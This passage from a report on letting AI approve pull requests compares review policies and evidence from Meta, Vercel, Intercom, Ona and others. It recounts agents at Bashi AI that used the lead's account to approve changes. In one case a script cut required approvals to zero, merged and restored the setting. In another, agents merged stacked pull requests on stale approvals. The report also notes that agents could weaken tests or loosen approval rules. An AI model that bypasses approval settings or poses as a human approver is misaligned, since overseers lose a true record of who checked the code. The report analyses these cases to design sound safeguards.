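The difference in how Vercel and Meta treat refactoring matters most. An edit like the one to `getTokenList` is intended as a refactoring and has nothing to do with payments or security. Under Vercel's categories, it would probably merge without review unless the file had a code owner. Meta's model has to assess whether behaviour stays the same, so it at least has to take into account what `Arrays.asList` returns. It could still get this wrong, since it may not have information about how callers use the list.

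Vercel's treatment of tests is also risky, because if an agent weakened the discount test, that edit would count as low-risk. Meta's list mentions only added tests, although another passage in the paper refers more loosely to test updates.

Vercel is right, though, to let some behaviour-changing edits through. A new button colour changes what users see, but a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Vercel mostly sorts changes by the damage they could do, which works well for a website's appearance and less well for shared code whose callers are hard to find. A team with a different kind of code could not use either company's revert rate to predict its own.

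### Results from other companies

There is little sign so far that Meta or Vercel has reported follow-up results, or that outside researchers have repeated either test. The closest thing to a replication is two other companies' accounts of their own systems.

Intercom, a software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it now approves over 19% of its pull requests with AI alone. It reverted none of the just over 100 pull requests in a pilot, which rules out a revert rate above about 3%. Another 497 pull requests written by Claude then merged without a human reviewer in four weeks, but Intercom doesn't give a revert rate for them.

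Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code and 5.39% of human-written backend code. These rates compare code by who wrote it, so they don't show the effect of removing human reviewers. Over 93% of Intercom's pull requests are agent-driven and AI alone approves about 19%, so people must still approve most of the AI-written code. Developers may also give agents the easier tasks.

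Dave North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a similar system at Rewind, which backs up data for other businesses. The system marks around 40% of pull requests as suitable for approval by AI alone, and Rewind has traced no reverts or incidents to these pull requests. But these results cover only two weeks, and in the first week the system posted verdicts without approving anything. Many of the pull requests were one-line updates to internal libraries that had already passed their own tests.

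When people also reviewed pull requests that Rewind's system had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99% of the time. The system posts its verdict on the pull request, so reviewers could have seen it first and may have been influenced by it.

All four companies report good results, but a company whose trial went badly would be less likely to write about it.

### What reverts and incidents leave out

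Teams count reverts because they are easy to count. But a developer who finds a fault often merges a correction on top of the faulty change instead of reverting it, so the revert rate doesn't include that change.

In about 70% of the corrections to agents' work that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the same agent made the original change and opened the fix. A team's revert rate could therefore look normal even if its agent regularly breaks things and repairs them. Low-risk changes should need correction less often than agents' pull requests in general, which need it 4.5% of the time. But even at a quarter of that rate, seven or eight of Vercel's 671 would have needed a correction.

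#### Slow defects

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when and why later commits changed or deleted them. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's lines. Within the same projects and for similar files, bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's.

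The estimated revert rate was 42% higher for agents, but the plausible range ran from 43% lower to about 3.5 times as high. The data showed a clear difference in bug fixes but not in reverts, so a team that watched only reverts could easily miss the problem.

Xia and Miller also looked at how often each project merged pull requests without review. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged without review, agents' lines needed about 6% more maintenance relative to people's. This is a weak reason for caution about skipping review. "Maintenance" here means any later change to a line, including harmless ones, and all the project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways. As far as the study shows, the projects didn't select low-risk changes to merge without review, so the result doesn't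 apply directly to a system like RADAR.

#### Maintainability

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used the analysis tool SonarQube to compare Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were code smells, which can make working code difficult to change later, and the tool rated many of them as major or critical. Bugs were less common but often severe. The researchers conclude that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

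Developers rarely revert a change because a function is slightly too long or repeats code from another file. But if thousands of such changes merge, every later task may take longer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture long-term maintainability, and He and colleagues warn that merge, revert and follow-up-fix rates don't either.

#### Shared knowledge

Reviews also tell people what their colleagues are changing. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments were about defects, although most developers said finding defects was a main reason for reviewing. Many also valued reviews for learning from each other and keeping up with the team's work. If nobody reads the small changes, the person on call may first see that code during an outage.

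This loss is probably small for formatting, since a moved bracket teaches a reviewer little. It could be greater for refactorings, which move and rename code. At Vercel, developers still asked for a review on 43% of low-risk pull requests, and the company says some teams like reviews for collaboration and sharing knowledge. But 70% of those reviews had no comments, so it is unclear how much anyone learned from them.

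Adams and colleagues think the trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is favourable at Meta for now, because RADAR's diffs differ so much from the ones people usually review. They cite a network analysis as evidence for this, but the paper does not include it. They also think the balance may shift as RADAR approves more kinds of change.

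## Approval rules for a shared repository

Revert and incident rates measure how often merged code caused problems, but people also use approvals for purposes other than preventing problems. A team has to know what it expects from an approval before it can decide who or what may give one.

### What an approval is for

An approval can do four jobs:

1. Confirm that the code works.
2. Agree that the team wants the change.
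3. Name someone who will answer for the change and fix it if it fails.
4. Let at least one other person know what has changed.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes code review as a quality check that teams also use to share knowledge, negotiate responsibility and decide which contributions to accept.

Software that can do only the first of the four jobs can't replace a person's approval, though this is easy to miss because one click on "Approve" does all four. Suppose an agent adds a discount for returning customers, and every test passes. The tests can't show whether the shop can afford the discount. If it goes wrong on a Saturday night, somebody has to know that it exists and switch it off.

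How much of this a person has to do depends on the class of edit:

| Class of edit | Confirm it works | Agree it is wanted | Name someone responsible | Spread knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-made formatting | A tool can do this | Settled when the team chose the formatter | Owner of the formatter's settings | Not needed |
| Local rename | A tool can do this | Rarely in doubt | Whoever gave the agent the task | Not needed |
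| Rename with wider reach | Tools, plus someone who knows the outside users | Needed | Owner of the interface or data | Needed by everyone who uses the name |
| Claimed refactoring | Comparison with the old program, plus a reviewer | Needed | Owner of the code | Needed by people who work on that code |
| Logic change | Tests, plus a reviewer | Always needed | A named person | Usually needed |
| Tests and configuration | Hard for tools | Needed | Owner of the tested code or the service | Usually needed |

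Refactorings need someone's agreement even if they don't change behaviour, because colleagues who know the old structure will have to learn the new one. Approvals also spread knowledge, but that is the easiest of their purposes to achieve another way. A team can circulate a weekly list of merged refactorings without making anyone's work wait for a colleague to read it.

### Rules for each class of edit

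These rules are a judgement based on the evidence about each class, not a policy that anyone has tested as a whole.

| Class of edit | Evidence required | Approver | Before or after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-made formatting | Running the formatter on the old files gives exactly the agent's files | Software | Before; people read a sample afterwards |
| Local rename | Every reference still reaches the same declaration, and nothing else has changed | Software | Before; people read a sample afterwards |
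| Rename with wider reach | Full build, tests and a text search for the old name; for public names and stored data, a plan to keep the old name working | Owner of the interface or data | Before |
| Claimed refactoring | Old and new versions agree on generated inputs, including through existing callers | A reviewer who knows the callers | Before |
| Logic change | A description of the new behaviour, and tests whose expected results a person has checked | Someone who can decide whether the team wants it | Before, unless little is at stake |
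| Tests and configuration | For a new test, proof that it fails on faulty code; for a weakened test, a reason; for settings, a comparison of the loaded values and a trial run | Owner of the tested code or the service | Before |

Approval after merging suits edits that the team can easily correct the next day, such as new wording on a button. It doesn't suit edits to code that sends emails or deletes accounts, because reverting the edit can't undo harm already done.

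The row for refactorings is stricter than the practice at Meta and Vercel, which let some refactorings merge without anyone reading them. It is stricter because shared code often has callers that nobody on the team can see, and the available classifiers miss some changes in behaviour. A team whose code has no outside callers could reasonably relax this rule for small refactorings once it has a good record with them.

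### What reviewers say they would accept

The rules above are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the edit, but many reviewers would make a distinction. In a survey that appeared in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners about eight kinds of change. The respondents had experience of code review, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. For each kind, they rated how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed the automated checks without asking for more explanation. This table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

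| Kind of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrent or asynchronous code | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring had by far the largest drop. Respondents also distinguished refactoring sharply from cleanup when the author was human, which suggests they treat "no change in behaviour" as a claim that needs support.

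The gaps between the columns are probably larger than the true effect of authorship. Respondents always answered the question about human authors first, so they may have exaggerated the contrast when answering the one about AI. The AI question also put more emphasis on human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on that effect. Question order can't explain the differences within the first column, which matter most for sorting edits by class.

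A second paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), also reports answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, almost certainly the same people as in the first. The two papers have the same four authors and ethics approval number. Both report 261 responses, with 22 excluded, and the numbers from each of the five leading countries match exactly. The papers should therefore count as one survey rather than two that agree.

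In the second paper, 19.4% of respondents would block a change if part of it remained uncertain and the author was human, compared with 43.9% if the author was AI. Unclear ownership was a common reason to pause for 14.6% of respondents when the author was human and 29.3% when it was AI. Respondents also chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" about twice as often for AI-authored changes, but showed no greater interest in a named maintenance owner. They seem to want someone who accepts responsibility for the change, and listing an owner's name doesn't prove that anyone has accepted it.

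All of these findings are about what people say they would do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written, and the label made no clear difference. The case for stricter rules based on authorship alone is therefore weak. There is a better case for asking every author for evidence that suits the edit, such as a rollback plan for a database change. Respondents asked for this kind of evidence in a third of their 171 usable suggestions for team rules.

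### Supporting rules

The table works only if each pull request is reliably classified and keeps its class until it is merged. Five more rules help with this, and each has a drawback.

#### Split mixed changes

A merge accepts everything in a pull request, so the whole pull request must meet the strictest rule that applies to any part of it. Splitting the pull request lets the low-risk edits merge sooner.

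Splitting can also create work and confusion, especially when the parts depend on each other. Agents often handle this with a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one builds on the branch of the one below. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one stack at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software using Claude Code. An agent had built a change as eight stacked pull requests, and an engineer approved all eight. The agent then merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below, so the agent merged six of the seven with approvals for an older version, before the tests on the new version had started.

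Nothing blocked these merges because the team's rules covered only the main and production branches. By the time the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub had cancelled the old approval, so the change needed a new approval as well as a passing test, and it got both. But the combined change was 1,325 lines across 56 files, and the record can't show whether the engineer read it as closely as the separate parts.

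A team can limit the extra work by splitting a change only where its parts need different approvers. It should also apply its rules to the version that is merged into the main branch, since the code may have changed after it was approved.

#### Protect sensitive paths whatever the class

A person should always review changes to sensitive code, such as code for payments, login and deleting data, because a refactoring there can carry more risk than a logic change elsewhere. A person should also review changes to the files that control approval, such as workflow files, the list of code owners, agents' instruction files and the prompt of any model that classifies edits. Otherwise, an agent could loosen a rule in one pull request and use the looser rule in the next.

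Meta found path lists too broad for its code freezes, but breadth matters less when a list can only add a reviewer. The list still needs to be short, because people who must approve many harmless edits may stop reading them.

A path list doesn't protect settings stored outside the repository. At Bashi AI, agents could change the branch protection settings because they used the technical lead's account. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents temporarily switched off enforcement for administrators to make individual merges, under a recorded emergency procedure. The simplest protection is to give agents credentials that can't change these settings.

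#### Do not let the agent's own label decide

An agent's label can't reveal a change the agent made by accident, so no edit should skip review because of its label. The label is still useful because the agent has read the instruction and usually knows what it was trying to do.

The team can use the agent's label for an edit to choose which test to run, so that a wrong label does little damage. If the agent labels an edit "formatting", software reruns the formatter and sends the edit to a reviewer if the output doesn't match the agent's version.

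The same rule makes sense for people, who have an obvious reason to call their own work low-risk when that means a shorter wait.

#### Cancel approvals when the code changes

An approval applies to the version the reviewer saw. If an agent could push another commit and keep the approval, it could merge code that nobody had checked. GitHub can cancel approvals automatically when new commits arrive.

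This can create a lot of repeated work. In under three weeks at Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 cases the new commit brought in the latest code from the main branch, in 51 a person or agent had rewritten the branch's history, and in 26 there were new commits on top. One engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", so such an approval probably doesn't confirm much.

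Gerrit, a code-review system that many open-source projects use, offers a way to avoid this. It compares each new version of a change with the previous one and assigns a "change kind". The main kinds are:

- **No change:** the code, its starting point and the commit message are all the same.
- **No code change:** only the commit message is different.
- **Trivial rebase:** the same edit now starts from newer code, and Gerrit could move it there without conflicts.
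- **Rework:** anything else.

The team chooses which kinds keep an existing approval. It could reasonably carry approvals over for the first three and cancel them for rework. Gerrit makes the comparison itself, so an agent can't keep an approval just by describing its last commit as trivial.

Even a trivial rebase can break a program. Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request that calls `send_receipt`, and a colleague then renames that function to `email_receipt` on the main branch. The two edits affect different lines, so the rebase produces no conflict, but the call now fails. The approval can carry over, but the tests have to run again on the combined code.

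Approvals by software are simpler because they take almost no effort to repeat. WordPress VIP's bot withdraws its approval if a later commit disqualifies the pull request.

Reviewers should avoid conditional approvals. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone corrected a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged without the correction. The engineer should have requested changes, which GitHub does not count as approval.

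#### Sample automatically approved changes

An edit wrongly labelled low-risk may not cause a revert or an incident for months, so the team should have people read a random sample of the edits that software approved. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these edits contain a mistake that a reader would notice. At 25 edits a week, this takes 12 weeks.

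A team may be tempted to skip this review to save time, and reviewers may read carelessly when the code has already merged. The team can check for careless reading by adding a few edits with known faults to the sample, while keeping those edits clearly separate from the real code. Reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's reasons until they have formed their own view. The sample should include enough edits from each class, because the team can learn nothing about renames from a thousand correct formatting edits.

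### Rules that companies have written

Ona, which sells automated code review, has one of the more detailed public policies. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, sets out six conditions. An AI agent can approve a pull request only if it changes fewer than 1,000 lines and leaves all of these alone:

- database migrations
- definitions of the data that services exchange
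- infrastructure and continuous integration settings
- login and permissions
- audit logs and monitoring

The agent also has to find no other problem that needs a person's attention.

Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes, and it requires a senior manager's approval for any change to the criteria, the prompt or the AI model. These are good safeguards, but none of the six conditions requires behaviour to stay the same. The `getTokenList` edit would meet all six, and so would an edit that weakened the discount test. Catching either edit would then depend on the agent's reading of the code.

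Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and that merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149 over four weeks. He gives no revert or incident rates, so these figures show only that the work went faster. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time.

Camunda makes software for automating business processes. Its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* requires a second person to review each pull request, except for low-risk ones that an AI has already reviewed. The low-risk list includes documentation and typing errors, configuration changes, and simple fixes to continuous integration jobs and release processes. Ona, by contrast, sends infrastructure and continuous integration settings to a person.

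Ona's rule is safer, because configuration errors often cause outages. Camunda's may be less risky than it looks, because the team still requires a second person for changes that affect production or business logic. The team presumably means settings for its own build tools. But a release process affects what customers receive, and the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular change is low-risk.

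At WordPress VIP, a bot approves a pull request only if every change in it qualifies, so one line of PHP logic stops automatic approval of a large formatting edit. This is a simple way to handle mixed changes, but the bot's list of approved file types includes `.md`, so it would approve deleting a testing instruction from `AGENTS.md`.

Amazon's reported rule depends on the author's seniority rather than the type of edit. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on Financial Times reporting from March 2026. The rule followed a series of outages, and an internal briefing reportedly linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

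Amazon disputes that account of the outages. A spokesperson told IT Brew that only one outage was related to AI, none involved AI-generated code, and Amazon Web Services was not involved (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*). IT Brew doesn't report any comment on the sign-off rule.

If The Decoder's description is accurate, a junior engineer who uses AI to correct a comment needs a senior engineer's approval, while a senior engineer who uses it to change payment code needs only the ordinary review. The rule gives people a reason not to mention that they used AI. But it has the advantage of not needing a classifier, which may have mattered to a company that wanted to act quickly.

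#### The Claude Code team

Anthropic uses automated review much more widely. The company says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that it runs a team of review agents on nearly every internal pull request. It introduced them because code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and many pull requests were getting only a quick skim. The agents post their findings as comments on the code, but Manji notes that they don't approve pull requests. They provide evidence for an approver, a smaller role than the AI reviewer has at Ona.

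The team that builds Claude Code still reviews critical changes manually but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers", according to Simon Willison, a developer who published a transcript of a discussion with team members. This resembles a path rule because the use of human review depends on the part of the product. It should work well if mistakes in the outer layers are easy to see and undo.

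The effect on shared knowledge could be larger. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Few people fully understand any large program, so this may not be a great loss. But such a team can't assume that an approver knows what calls the changed code, so it has to find out from tests and searches.

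Manji reports that Anthropic merges over 30,000 changes a day and now runs its automated tests after merging but before deployment. A faulty edit can therefore reach other developers before the tests catch it, though it shouldn't reach users.

### Who the record names as the approver

A rule that requires a person's approval works only if the team can tell that a person gave it. GitHub records which account approved a change, but agents at Bashi AI used people's accounts, so that record alone couldn't show whether a person had approved it.

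The company has three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, some reviewed colleagues' pull requests, and others merged changes. Manji matched the approval and merge commands in saved session transcripts with GitHub's records to find out what the agents had done.

From 3 to 16 October 2026, 263 pull requests merged into the main branch, not counting those from a dependency bot. Every one had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Of those 71, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work, although possibly no person had read the code.

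Manji decided to accept some of the changes behind the 71 approvals and had an agent submit the approval, but left the other decisions to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded who made each decision, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 changes a person decided to accept.

The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, and these may not be purely human either. One engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. The decision is still human, but the engineer could easily miss what the agents miss.

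The 27% comes from two weeks at one small company, in a study by the person who set up the workflow, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. The count looks reliable, because a manual check of a random sample of 15 approvals that Manji had matched to agents confirmed all 15.

Accounts can also be misleading in public projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in the open-source project crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents did the review. For 162 of them, it is the only comment from an account other than the author's. Readers can see that an AI wrote the comment, but a study that counts reviews by account could easily record it as human.

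#### Giving agents their own accounts

The first step is to give each agent its own account. On GitHub, a person who asks Copilot for a change can't provide the required approval for it. There is no equivalent rule for other agents without separate accounts, because GitHub can't distinguish them from their users.

Even with separate accounts, one agent could approve another's work because, as Manji points out, the permission to open pull requests on GitHub also lets an account submit reviews. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. For the classes of change that software may approve, the team would need a separate rule that openly names the software.

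An agent's note that "the lead approved this" isn't good evidence, since the agent could write it without asking. A person has to approve the change through an account that no agent can use. This is slightly slower, and the person can still approve without reading. But the team knows whom to ask, and it can write down what approval means, such as having read every line or only having checked the agents' findings and accepted the result.

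Bashi AI hadn't yet made these changes three days after the study period ended, so there is no evidence of how well they work there.

### What auditors require

Companies that handle other businesses' data often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how the company protects that data. Manji explains that CC8.1, the criterion covering software changes, calls for a company to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't require a second person to review each one. The company chooses its own controls and has to show the auditor that it follows them.

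This allows for automatic approval. At Ona, an AI agent can approve a low-risk pull request, but a person always clicks the merge button, and Stark treats that click as the approval for SOC 2. That person often seems to be the pull request's author, because Stark attributes part of the speed-up to engineers merging while they still have the work in mind. In those cases, Ona's record would show that a human took responsibility for the change, but not that a second human checked it.

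Other frameworks are stricter. A draft of SLSA, a set of requirements for protecting software against tampering, would require two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch. An author who merges with only an AI's approval probably wouldn't meet that requirement. Laws and contracts can add conditions, and Meta keeps code that falls under US financial-reporting law out of RADAR.

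A company can also run into trouble if it describes its controls inaccurately. Bashi AI had chosen approval by someone other than a change's author as its evidence for SOC 2. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to examine those 43 and assume that the technical lead gave each approval personally. Manji plans to disclose the use of agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its system. No auditor has assessed these records yet, so it isn't known whether disclosure will be enough.
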